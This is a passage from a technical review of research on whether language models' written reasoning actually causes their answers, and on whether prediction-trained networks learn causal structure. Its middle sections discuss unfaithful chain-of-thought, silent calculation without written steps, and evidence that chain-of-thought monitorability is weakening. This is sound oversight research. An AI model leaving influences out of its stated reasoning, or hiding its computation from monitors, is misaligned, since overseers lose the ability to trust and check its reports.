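Researchers can combine several of these tests to estimate a causal graph whose variables are the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning while keeping the instruction fixed. Separately, they added a wrong suggestion to the instruction while keeping the reasoning fixed. If an edit lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount, they drew an arrow from the edited part to the answer.

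This gives four possible structures. The last two columns show how often each occurred in 30 model-task combinations for ordinary language models and 30 for reasoning models.

| Structure | Reasoning affects answer | Instruction affects answer directly | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
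| Isolation | No | No | 27% | 3% |

Fu and colleagues consider the causal chain ideal because the instruction affects the answer only through the written reasoning. In the common-cause structure, the instruction produces the reasoning and the answer separately, so the reasoning explains an answer the model already has.

GPT-4's arithmetic results show how much the causal structure can vary with the task. Randomizing its written reasoning cut accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%, so those answers depended on the written steps. On nine-digit addition, the same edit cut accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy on addition to 82.6%, which makes addition a common-cause case.

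The addition result suggests that isolation, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model has memorised the answers, could have another explanation. GPT-4 added nine-digit numbers correctly almost every time, even with useless reasoning in front of the answer. There are far too many pairs of such numbers for it to have memorised their sums, so it must have been able to add without writing the steps down. A model that did this and also resisted the wrong suggestion would look like a case of isolation.

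Using statistical significance to decide which arrows exist also makes the graphs less comparable than they appear. On a logic test with 204 questions, random reasoning reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 7.1% of its original value, but the drop was not significant, so the graph has no arrow there. On addition, with 500 questions, a wrong suggestion reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by only 1.8%, but this drop was significant, so the graph includes an arrow. A missing arrow can therefore mean that the test was too small to detect an effect.

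Even a correctly identified chain doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. The researchers hold the reasoning fixed when they add a suggestion, so they measure only the suggestion's direct effect on the answer. If a suggestion biases the reasoning and the model then follows that reasoning, the suggestion has no direct effect. The structure is then an ideal chain, even though the text may leave out the suggestion, as it did in Turpin and colleagues' experiment.

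The same issue affects the results for DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long passage of "thinking" followed by a shorter explanation. Randomizing the thinking hardly changed its accuracy on multiplication (99.0% to 98.8%), while randomizing the explanation reduced it to 65.2%. The thinking may still have helped, because the first test kept the explanation fixed, along with any contribution the thinking had made to it.

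### The effect of reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens the causal link from reasoning to answer. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and attempts that end in a correct answer are reinforced. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, trained mainly this way, had the chain structure on five of six tasks. Three models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one's reasoning, had it on three of six.

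These models differ in other ways, so comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One was the base version, which had only learned to predict text, and the other had already learned to follow instructions.

For the base version, the results support the conclusion. The effect of random reasoning on arithmetic, measured as a share of the largest possible loss of accuracy, rose from 26.5% to 89.1%. On logic problems it rose slightly, from 38.3% to 41.2%. The effect of a wrong suggestion fell for both types of problem.

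For the instruction-following version, the number of tasks with the chain structure rose from one to four out of six, even though the average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell from 61.2% to 58.7%. More tasks had the chain structure because the effect of wrong suggestions fell from 7.5% to 5.5% on average and was no longer significant on some tasks. The training made this model harder to mislead on average, but did not make its answers depend more on its reasoning. On addition, the model became easier to mislead, with the effect of a wrong suggestion rising from 7.2% to 20.4%.

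So the claim holds for one of the two runs, and it is compatible with Anthropic's finding that disclosure of hints levels off during similar training. Rewarding correct answers favors text that helps a model solve hard problems, whether or not that text lists everything that influenced the model.

### Removing shared concepts

Tests that edit the written reasoning treat the network as a black box. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) instead compares a model's internal processing when it answers directly and when it reasons first.

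Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into a small number of active features from a list of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of document, so researchers often call them concepts. The test has four steps:

1. Have the model answer a question directly, and record which features are active at the point where it gives the answer.
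2. Have it answer the same question after writing out its reasoning, and record the features again.
3. Find the features that are active both times.
4. Repeat the direct answer with those shared features subtracted from the activations, and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop would be 0.6. The researchers treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the concepts present after the reasoning also support the direct answer.

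The test was run on five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Removing the shared features substantially lowered the probability of the answer, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run had almost no effect. The drop is therefore specific to the shared features and not just damage from altering the network.

The amount of overlap, however, poorly predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median drop, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two runs can share many concepts that hardly affect the answer, or only a few that affect it greatly. Similar activations in the two runs are therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Using probes, Huang and Chang found the same gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses.

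The drop also varied by layer. It was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers. A single faithfulness score for a model would hide this variation.

Some of the features that mattered had no counterpart in the written reasoning. In a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for Pinyin spellings of Chinese names and another for examination-style text. Features like these may help the network process the question without being steps in an argument. A large drop shows that the answer depends on the shared features, but not that they encode the reasons given in the text.

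Wang and colleagues used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. This prevents a change of answer from complicating the comparison, but it leaves out the questions on which reasoning changed the answer, where the text most clearly had an effect.

Fu and colleagues also use "faithful" in a different sense from the one behind the causal graphs. A model might settle on an answer using certain concepts, then write an explanation that activates the same concepts. It could do well on the concept-removal test, since those concepts support its answer. But if random reasoning left its answer unchanged, Fu and colleagues would classify its text as unfaithful. Both results would be correct, because the concept-removal test checks whether the explanation draws on the same concepts as the answer, while Fu and colleagues test whether the answer needs the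 explanation.

### Training a model to follow its reasoning

If models ignore their written steps, developers could train them not to. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, propose a method known as causal consistency regularization or counterfactual sensitivity regularization. During training, the model writes its reasoning T for a question X. A second, smaller model then makes a small edit that breaks the logic, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, to produce an altered version T′. The training minimises

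L = L_task − λ · D( p(Y | T, X), p(Y | T′, X) )

where L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, D measures how much the model's probabilities for the answer Y differ between the two versions (the paper uses Kullback–Leibler divergence), and λ sets how much this difference counts. The second term rewards the model for changing its answer when the reasoning breaks. It applies only if a checking program accepts the original reasoning and rejects the edited version.

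After ordinary training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, logical edits changed 22.4% of a model's correct answers. After training with the new method, they changed 85.1%, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.5%. Types of edit that the model hadn't seen in training changed between 64% and 76% of its correct answers.

A model could score well by changing its answer whenever anything in the text changed, so Akter and colleagues also tested edits that preserved the meaning. On medical questions, the trained model kept its answer after 86.2% of these edits, compared with 65.8% for a model given ordinary training, so it had become less sensitive to wording as well as more sensitive to logic.

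It is less clear whether this amounts to faithfulness. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is 12, and an edit leaves the reasoning with the line "20+8=12". The ordinary model still answers 12, while the trained model answers 28. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the trained model depends on its reasoning. But the edited line still contains 12, so the ordinary model may have copied its answer from the text. It may instead have detected that the plus sign was wrong. The trained model must have done the addition itself, because 28 appears nowhere in the line. Both models could be using the text but following different parts of it.

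The example also shows a drawback of sensitivity. A person who found a wrong sign in their notes would ideally correct it and still answer 12. The training penalises that response because it counts an unchanged answer as a failure to use the reasoning.

A model could also pass the test without getting its answers from the text. It might work out an answer internally, then give that answer if the written steps are consistent and a different one if they aren't. Edits would then change its answers almost every time, even though unedited reasoning contributes nothing to its answers. The results on new types of edit make it unlikely that the model merely memorised particular swaps, but they don't rule out that it learned to detect errors in general.

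The published score counts every changed answer. A stricter measure would count only changes to the answer that the edited step implies. Changing 0.40 to 0.30 in the supplement reasoning should give 0.30, and any other new answer would count against the model. Even this measure would show only that the model can follow a step it is given. To show that the answer normally comes from the written reasoning, a researcher would also need evidence that the model cannot reach the answer without it.

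Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, rather than editing the reasoning. They report that this makes the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helps monitors predict unsafe responses. This is useful for oversight, but it does not show that the reasoning causes the answer, because both could result from a decision the model had already made.

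### Reasoning that models don't write down

The silent calculation in these examples is becoming more realistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in a model's initial training to better reasoning without a written chain of thought. Some changes to a network's design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains, which is a reason for caution about the benefits that Fu and colleagues attribute to this kind of training.

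The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar trend in pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that a recent model solved much harder mathematics problems without written steps than earlier models could.

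These findings concern what models can do without written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing steps may still use the steps when it does write them. But the findings make older results a poor guide to newer systems. GPT-4 needed written steps for three-digit multiplication but not for nine-digit addition, and a stronger model might not need them for either. The supplement question takes only a few multiplications, so a correct written solution from a current model is weak evidence that the model needed to write it.

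Editing a model's written reasoning is more informative on problems that the model solves only with written reasoning. On these problems the text must contribute something, even if only extra room for computation, and edits to individual steps can show whether their content matters. When a model succeeds without any text, edits to its reasoning can't reveal how it did so. That requires experiments on its activations, such as interchange interventions, which replace some of the model's activations on one input with those from another.

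## Training experiments with known causal systems

Nobody has a list of the causes that a commercial language model should represent, so it's hard to know what to look for in its activations. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining their own causal systems, generating text from them and training a new network on that text alone. They know the right answer to every question about the system, the variables and causal links that a correct internal model would contain, and what the training text left out.

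Knowing the system also allows a stricter control for probes. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter network on a million short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each example gave the start, the end and the commands, but not the steps in between. Probes could partly recover those hidden steps from the network's activations. However, a probe might only be reading the commands from the activations and working out the robot's moves itself. Jin and Rinard therefore trained the same kind of probe to predict where the robot would have been if the commands had meant something else, such as "turn right" meaning "turn left". This task is just as hard for the probe, but the network had never learned the altered meanings, so any extra accuracy on the true meanings must come from the network.

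On one set of hidden steps, the more flexible probes were right about 48% to 51% of the time, and the network contributed 12 to 15 percentage points. On another set, they were right 52% to 58% of the time, but the network contributed only 4 to 7 points, so ranking the sets by raw accuracy gave the wrong order for the network's contribution.

### A network trained on 59,049 causal systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested Pearl's claim that training on prediction can't take a network beyond association. Their systems have four variables, each with the equation

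Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ

Each variable is a constant, plus a weighted sum of the variables before it, plus noise. There are four constants and six coefficients between variables, and each of these ten numbers can be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems, and the researchers used them all. A coefficient of 0 means there is no arrow between the two variables.

The training text has two kinds of string. A DATA string gives one noisy result from a system, usually after an intervention. For example, one string begins "DATA A R T Q DO V3 -1.5", which means that someone set V3 to −1.5 in the system named ARTQ. The string then lists the resulting values, including −1.3 for V4 and −0.3 for V1.

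An INFERENCE string contains a counterfactual question and its answer. For example, one begins "INFERENCE C I F V OBS V2 -0.3 DO V1 -2.0". This means that V2 was observed to be −0.3 in system CIFV, and the question is what each variable would have been if V1 had been −2.0. The string then gives a mean and standard deviation for each variable. For V4, these are 3.0 and 0.4.

These answers require abduction, action and prediction. In an invented system with V1 = 1 + U1 and V2 = V1 + U2, suppose V2 was 2 and V1 is unknown. Without noise, V2 would be 1, so the two noise terms must add up to 1. They are equally variable, so the best guess is 0.5 each. If V1 had been 0, V2 would have been 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 on average. Ignoring the observation would give 0. In the experiment, the observed values range from −5 to 5 while each noise term is typically a few tenths, so ignoring the observation would usually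 cause a large error.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a twelve-layer transformer to predict the next token in about 350 million of these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, the training data included only DATA strings. On counterfactual questions about those systems, the network's average error in the mean was 0.016. Answers have one decimal place, so this is equivalent to being off by 0.1 in about one of every six answers. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.24. The network did no better on systems for which the training data included worked counterfactuals, where its error was 0.017.

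### What the withheld systems show

Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have combined the structure of each withheld system, which it learned from that system's DATA strings, with a general method for counterfactuals, which it learned from the INFERENCE strings of other systems. The network can't have memorised the answers, because the text contained no counterfactuals for the withheld systems.

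The network has to identify the withheld system itself, because copying answers from similar systems would make it much less accurate. Copying is a more serious alternative because each system has 20 neighbours that differ from it in a single number, and on average more than 19 of a withheld system's neighbours came with worked counterfactuals. But changing one number by 1 often changes an answer by far more than 0.016.

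The conclusion is therefore well supported for this family of systems. The withheld systems fill small gaps in a grid that the training text otherwise covers completely, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work with a fifth variable, a coefficient of 2 or a curved relationship.

The network also didn't have to discover how counterfactuals work, because it had correct worked examples for 58,049 systems. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, under which even complete experimental data usually don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. The INFERENCE strings supply the missing assumption that each variable keeps the same noise when something else changes. If the strings had been generated with new noise after every intervention, the network would presumably have learned to answer that way.

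Even so, this result is a counterexample to the strong form of Pearl's claim. The network was trained only to predict text, and it learned to answer third-level (counterfactual) questions about systems whose counterfactuals were not in its training data.

### Reading and editing the causal model

To find out whether the network represented the systems, Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes to read each of the ten numbers from its activations at the last letter of a system's name. They trained the probes on 57,049 systems and tested them on 1,000 others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows the probes' accuracy, as a percentage, in six of the twelve layers, where w12 is V1's effect on V2, w11 is V1's constant, and so on.

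| Layer | w11 | w12 | w13 | w14 | w22 | w23 | w24 | w33 | w34 | w44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| 3 | 49 | 40 | 36 | 35 | 39 | 37 | 34 | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | 42 | 38 | 52 | 58 | 44 | 44 | 58 | 42 |
| 7 | 100 | 76 | 59 | 45 | 70 | 77 | 60 | 56 | 69 | 50 |
| 9 | 98 | 76 | 65 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 66 | 49 | 67 | 45 |
| 12 | 96 | 72 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 67 | 66 | 43 | 66 | 46 |

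The names are arbitrary and the probes were tested on systems that weren't in their training data, so they can't have memorised which name goes with which numbers. Probes on the first layer do no better than chance, which suggests that the names themselves carry no information about the numbers, so the later layers must add it.

Only w11 is fully readable, though, and the probes never exceed 50% on w44. The network's answers are almost perfect and depend on all ten numbers, so it must have the rest in some form that a linear probe can't read at that position. It may instead store other quantities, such as total effects. V1 affects V3 both directly and through V2, and a question about setting V1 alone requires only the total effect, w13 + w12 × w23. A network that stored this total could answer the question without representing w13 separately.

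The results for layer 7 fit this idea. For adjacent variables (w12, w23 and w34), the direct effect is the total effect, and the probes are right 69% to 77% of the time. Accuracy falls to about 60% when one variable lies in between, and to 45% when two do. But most of this pattern is gone by layer 9, so total effects explain the results only partly at best. Butkus (2025) mentions that the researchers also decoded the systems with more flexible, non-linear probes. Such a probe could convert total effects into direct ones by itself, so its success would show that the information is present, but not that the network represents the arrows separately.

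The researchers also edited the representation. In their example, they asked the network what each variable in system ARTQ would have been if V3 had been 0.9, given that V1 was −0.8 and V4 was −0.3. V1 has no direct effect on V2 in ARTQ, so w12 is 0. The researchers adjusted the activations in layer 3 in small steps until the probe's output for w12 changed from 0 to 1. The network's answers were then correct for a version of ARTQ with an added arrow from V1 to V2.

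This is much better evidence than the probes alone that the network uses the information they decode. But one case is limited evidence, and only the answers for V2 and V4 could show whether the edit worked. The answers for V1 and V3 don't depend on w12, because V1 was observed and the question leaves it unchanged, and the question itself sets V3.

It is also odd that the edit worked in layer 3, where the probe for w12 is right only 40% of the time. Probes similarly did badly in parts of Huang and Chang's counting network where the activations strongly affected the output. To rule out luck, one would want to edit all ten numbers across many systems and compare the results with those of random edits of the same size. Butkus says the full conference paper has more quantitative results on the edits.

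### Inferring a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers on text about a cause and its two effects. Each transformer has 4,051 parameters, few enough that a person can follow its calculation from beginning to end. The cause and effects are each either + or −. The cause is + half the time, and each effect independently matches it with probability p. The system has three versions, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each version has its own set of symbols. The text gives the three values in random order.

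The network learned to predict the cause from both effects in two of the three versions. In the third, it learned to predict the cause from a single effect, but the researchers never trained it to do so from both. The experiment tests whether the network can use what it learned in these cases to infer the third version's cause from both effects.

Before any evidence, the correct odds that the cause is + are 1 to 1. With p = 0.8, a + effect is four times as likely if the cause is + as if it is − (0.8 against 0.2), so one such effect makes the odds 4 to 1. A second multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If the two effects disagree, they cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 1. Each effect adds the same amount to the log odds or subtracts it.

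The networks generalised imperfectly. On the withheld cases, they almost always identified the cause as the variable still to come, and they gave the correct value the highest probability, but that probability was too low when the two effects agreed. Their predictions on the withheld cases were about ten times further from the exact probabilities than on the text as a whole, though still much closer than a random baseline.

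This happens because the attention step roughly averages the representations of the two effects. The average can show which way the evidence points, but it is the same for two + effects as for one, so it can't be used to distinguish odds of 4 to 1 from odds of 16 to 1.

The networks recover the difference in the final normalisation, a standard step that divides the activations by their overall size. Most of that size comes from the part of each representation that identifies the variable. These parts are arranged so that averaging two of them gives a result about half as large, so after two effects the network divides by a smaller number and the evidence comes out larger. If the size came only from the identifying parts, the evidence would exactly double on the logarithmic scale, as it should. On the withheld cases the activations shrink only 67% as much as they do in the other two versions,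 which explains why the networks are underconfident there.

Mohammadpour and Franke then edited the network's belief directly, by adding to the activations along the direction that carries the evidence. This is a test of causal abstraction, in which the same change to a network and to a simpler causal model should have matching effects. It's a demanding test because one edit has to change two predictions by different amounts. When p = 0.8 and the chance that the cause is + is 80%, the chance that an unseen effect is + should be

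0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If an edit raises the first figure to 94%, the second should rise only to about 76%. Across the range of edits, the predictions for the effect followed this relationship closely, and most closely when p was highest. This result covers all 45 networks and all three versions of the system, unlike the single edit to ARTQ.

The mechanism is Bayesian reasoning about a variable that happens to be a cause, but nothing in the training text identifies it as one. The text would have exactly the same statistics if the first effect caused this variable, which in turn caused the second effect. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the variable's causal role can't be recovered in their set-up. In Pearl's terms, the networks reason at the level of association, while Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network was trained on interventions and counterfactuals.

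### Systems described only in the prompt

In both experiments, the networks learned about particular systems during training. But people often describe a new situation to a language model and immediately ask about it, so the model has to infer the causes from the prompt.

A counterfactual question of this kind might give three pairs of values for X and Y, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6.5), and ask what Y would have been in the third case if X had been 1. Suppose Y is some multiple of X plus noise. The first two pairs suggest that the multiple is 2, which makes the noise in the third pair 0.5, so the answer is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A network can use all the pairs to infer the multiple and the third to infer the noise, a step called abduction. But it could also get 2.5 without calculating the noise, by starting from 6.5 and subtracting 2 for each unit by which X falls. A correct answer therefore wouldn't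 show that abduction took place as a separate step, and a researcher would have to look for the noise in the network's activations.

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested questions about interventions in this way. He trained networks with 25.7 million parameters on a constant supply of new causal systems. Each prompt contained four records from a system and asked what Y would be after setting X to some value. Xun trained a separate network for each kind of record. The 50 test systems were all cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a hidden common cause makes X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y.

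| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Observations alone don't settle the effect, and Xun chose test systems in which following the correlation is always wrong, so the result in the first row isn't really a failure of reasoning. The second row is more worrying because the prompt there includes direct evidence of what X does. Some errors are inevitable with only two noisy interventions, but noise doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Xun removed the observations from the prompt, the same network got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems. The network could use the interventions, but it tended to follow the correlation when the prompt included both kinds of evidence.

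The third row may overstate how well the networks did, because raising X raises Y in every test system. A network that always predicted a positive effect would get a perfect score. In a separate check on CLadder questions, Xun found that his networks had learned a bias toward positive effects. Retraining with effects in random directions removed this bias on systems like those in training, but not on unfamiliar ones.

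More training on interventions didn't solve the problem when the prompts contained only observations. As Xun raised the share of training questions about interventions from zero to 100%, the predicted effects more than doubled in size but were still in the wrong direction. This is a concern for anyone hoping to teach causal reasoning by adding experimental results to the training data. A real prompt about a drug is likely to contain a trial result as well as observational data, such as sales figures or patient records.

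### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

A network can also predict a system almost perfectly without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws, because the force follows from the masses and positions.

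The model predicted forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the problem remained with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of data.

As in the barometer example, predicting what will happen is different from knowing what an intervention would change. Kepler described the shape of the orbits, which is enough to predict the path of an undisturbed planet. Newton's law also gives the result of doubling the sun's mass or pushing the planet off course. The training data contained no such disturbances, so the network did not need to learn their effects.

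Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of this test on other systems, including the board game Othello. They repeatedly trained a network on small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the state of the board, then compared its predictions for new sequences of moves. A network that had learned the game should treat two sequences alike if they lead to the same board, and usually differently if they don't. The networks they tested instead tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, which are all a network needs to predict in its original training.

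Vafa and colleagues argue that their test, unlike a probe, can distinguish between several descriptions of the board that can all be read from the same activations. However, a network might represent the forces somewhere and still fail to use them after a little extra training, so a good result is stronger evidence that the network represents the forces than a bad result is that it doesn't.

The orbit network and Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network were both trained on prediction, and the difference between them is probably due to what they had to predict. The orbit network could continue the orbits without knowing the forces, but Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network could not complete the INFERENCE strings accurately without information about each system's causes.

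### From artificial text to ordinary text

Ordinary text falls between these cases. Some of it, such as the results section of a paper on a new drug trial, is hard to predict without causal knowledge, but much of it is easier because writers repeat familiar claims in familiar words.

Even where causal knowledge helps predict ordinary text, a model will find it much harder to learn that knowledge from ordinary text than from artificial text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their network on about 3,000 records of each system, all in the same notation and under a unique name. A language model's training text may mention a supplement in a few trials and hundreds of advertisements, under several brand names, with "healthy" meaning something different each time. The worked counterfactuals in the experiment were also exactly right, unlike many that people write.

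The experiments show that a causal model, or an accurate method of inference, can develop from prediction alone. They don't show how often this happens in language models. Butkus lists real language models and more complex causal structures as open questions, and Mohammadpour and Franke say their results don't transfer directly to large models.

Larger networks won't necessarily do better. Xun repeated part of his experiment with a 930-million-parameter network. With mixed evidence, it still got the direction wrong in 31.8% of cases, compared with 6% for interventions alone. With interventions alone, the larger network got the direction right in 14 of the 50 systems, compared with 41 for the small one, mostly because it predicted no clear effect. It may have needed more training.

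Inspecting a large model is harder too. Butkus and Kriegeskorte knew they were looking for ten numbers, each with three possible values, and even then a linear probe could reliably read only one of them. Researchers could mix invented causal systems into the training text of a much larger model, withhold the counterfactuals for some of them, and repeat the probes and edits. They could then check their findings against known causal systems for at least a small part of what the model had learned.

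## Reading a causal graph out of a trained predictor

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network learned from text that included interventions and worked counterfactuals. Some researchers make a bolder claim about networks trained only to forecast ordinary records, such as weather readings or a car's fault log. They argue that the weights, gradients or attention of such a network reveal the causal graph of whatever produced the records. If they are right, every good forecaster could also be used for causal discovery, the task of estimating a causal graph from data.

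The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out reading a causal graph from a trained forecaster, because the forecaster's records are ordered in time and causes come before their effects. If we knew which of the two coins landed first, we would know which could be the copy. But time order alone can't show whether one coin affected the other or a third thing affected both.

### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on prediction. Series A "Granger-causes" series B if adding A's past to B's own past improves predictions of B.

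Suppose low pressure arrives at random on half of all days. The next day, a barometer needle shows whether it arrived, and is right 90% of the time. A storm breaks two days after low pressure arrives, and never otherwise. A forecaster with only a record of past storms is right half the time, and one who also has yesterday's needle reading is right 90% of the time. The needle therefore Granger-causes storms, although it doesn't cause them. If the records include the pressure, the forecast is always right and the needle adds nothing. A version of the test that takes every recorded series into account then correctly finds that the needle doesn't cause storms, but only because the records include the common cause.

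The test can also miss a real cause. If a thermostat perfectly offsets changes in the weather, the room stays at 20 degrees, and neither the weather nor the heater's output helps predict the room's temperature, though both affect it. Researchers usually assume that such exact cancellations don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

### Gradients

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove that forecasting does reveal the graph under certain conditions. For a target Y and one past value x, they define

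H = E[(∂ log p(Y | past) / ∂x)²]

where p is the true distribution of Y given everything recorded earlier and E is an average over the data. H measures how much the forecast distribution changes when x changes slightly. Under the theorem's assumptions, x directly affects Y exactly when H is above zero. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, only the slope of the best forecast matters. For Y = 2X + noise, the slope is 2 for X and 0 for any other variable, so the only arrow into Y comes from X.

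Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- any hidden influence on Y is unrelated to the other recorded variables, once Y's direct causes are known;
- no variable affects another within the same time step;
- the forecaster looks far enough back to include every direct cause;
- faithfulness holds.

The barometer example violates the first assumption when nobody records the pressure. Even a perfect forecaster would then rely on the needle, so more data or a larger network wouldn't remove the false arrow.

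Despite the paper's title, the theorem is not specific to transformers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any model that fits the distribution would work, and they found that a simple convolutional network often did about as well. On two of three realistic benchmark datasets, covering air quality and medicine, a small two-layer network recovered the graph better than their transformer.

In simulations, a transformer was trained to forecast, each forecast was traced back to its inputs, and arrows were drawn from the past values with the most influence. The graphs were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of drawn arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows found) and is 1 for a perfect graph. On simple linear data, the transformer scored 0.95, and two classical methods, DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM, scored 0.95 and 0.98. On nonlinear data with 25 variables, the transformer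 scored 0.60, while the best classical method, PCMCI, scored 0.39. But PCMCI scored slightly higher than the transformer on one kind of nonlinear data (0.62 against 0.58).

When the researchers added ten hidden variables to the linear system, the transformer's score fell to 0.60 and DYNOTEARS stayed at 0.93. The published figures suggest that the score fell because the readout picks a fixed number of causes for each variable, though the researchers attribute the fall to false links that the transformer learned from hidden causes. The readout's precision and recall are consistent with three picks for each of ten variables, or 30 arrows in every test. There were about 27 real arrows without hidden variables and only about 13 with them. The readout found every real arrow both times, but in the test with hidden variables its fixed number of picks added about 17 false ones. The test therefore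 can't show how much the hidden variables led the network to learn false links. They probably do cause errors, because PCMCI, which has no quota, went from about 25 false arrows to 53 when they were added.

The quota also gives the method information that an analyst of real data rarely has, because the simulator gave each variable three causes on average. The result does not yet extend to forecasters that people already use. When Wang and colleagues tried Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting network, without further training, it forecast well but produced noisy graphs.

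### Attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, read the graph from attention in GPT models, where one position can influence another only through attention. The attention output at each position is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones. Similarly, each variable in a linear SCM is a weighted sum of its own noise and the noise of the variables that directly or indirectly affect it. They equate the two sets of weights, so that attention weights represent total effects, and then infer the direct effects from them.

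For example, suppose that in a board game, move 0 affects move 1 with a weight of 0.5, and move 1 affects move 2 with a weight of 0.5. Move 0 then has a total effect of 0.25 on move 2, all of it through move 1. The method calculates the correlations these weights imply, finds that moves 0 and 2 are unrelated once move 1 is fixed, and removes the arrow between them.

This approach allows for hidden common causes, and where one could explain an arrow, it leaves open whether the arrow represents causation. But it assumes linear relations, Gaussian noise and faithfulness. It also treats the output of the earlier layers as independent noise, which is hard to accept when those layers have already mixed information between positions. Wang and colleagues found that raw attention reflected the graph fairly well in one-layer transformers but poorly in deeper ones, and they attribute the difference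 to this mixing.

Rohekar and colleagues tested their method on two existing networks, one trained on about 132,000 games of Othello and the other on 2.9 million games of chess. They gave the networks sequences of random legal moves and calculated how clearly each attention pattern separated dependent from independent moves. The networks were more likely to continue with a legal move when this "structural confidence" was high. In Othello, the difference was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. Disabling the attention heads (parallel attention units) with the lowest confidence also did less damage than disabling those with the highest.

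These results link clear attention patterns to legal moves, but they don't show that the recovered graphs are correct. An unfamiliar position could make both the attention less distinct and the next move worse, even if no causal graph were involved. The paper's example is a short Othello opening in which the graph correctly shows which moves made later ones possible. The rules of Othello would allow the same comparison for thousands of games, which would be a much better test.

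In a causal graph of ordinary text, the arrows join words. Even a perfect graph of a passage about the supplement would show which words made others likely, not whether the supplement affects health. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) say explicitly in *Models with a Cause* that they study this word-level structure. Their transformers, trained on artificial sequences, learned the independence relations that causal discovery needs by ranking probabilities correctly, without matching the exact values.

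### TRACE and event logs

Math and Lienhart (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the idea to logs of discrete events, such as the fault codes that a car records. TRACE starts with a network trained to predict the next event. To test whether event A directly affects a later event B, it works as follows:

1. Fill the places between A and B with random events, so that A can't influence the forecast through them.
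2. Calculate the probability of B with A in the log, and again with a random event in A's place.
3. Repeat this with many random fillings and average the difference.
4. Draw an arrow if the average exceeds a threshold.

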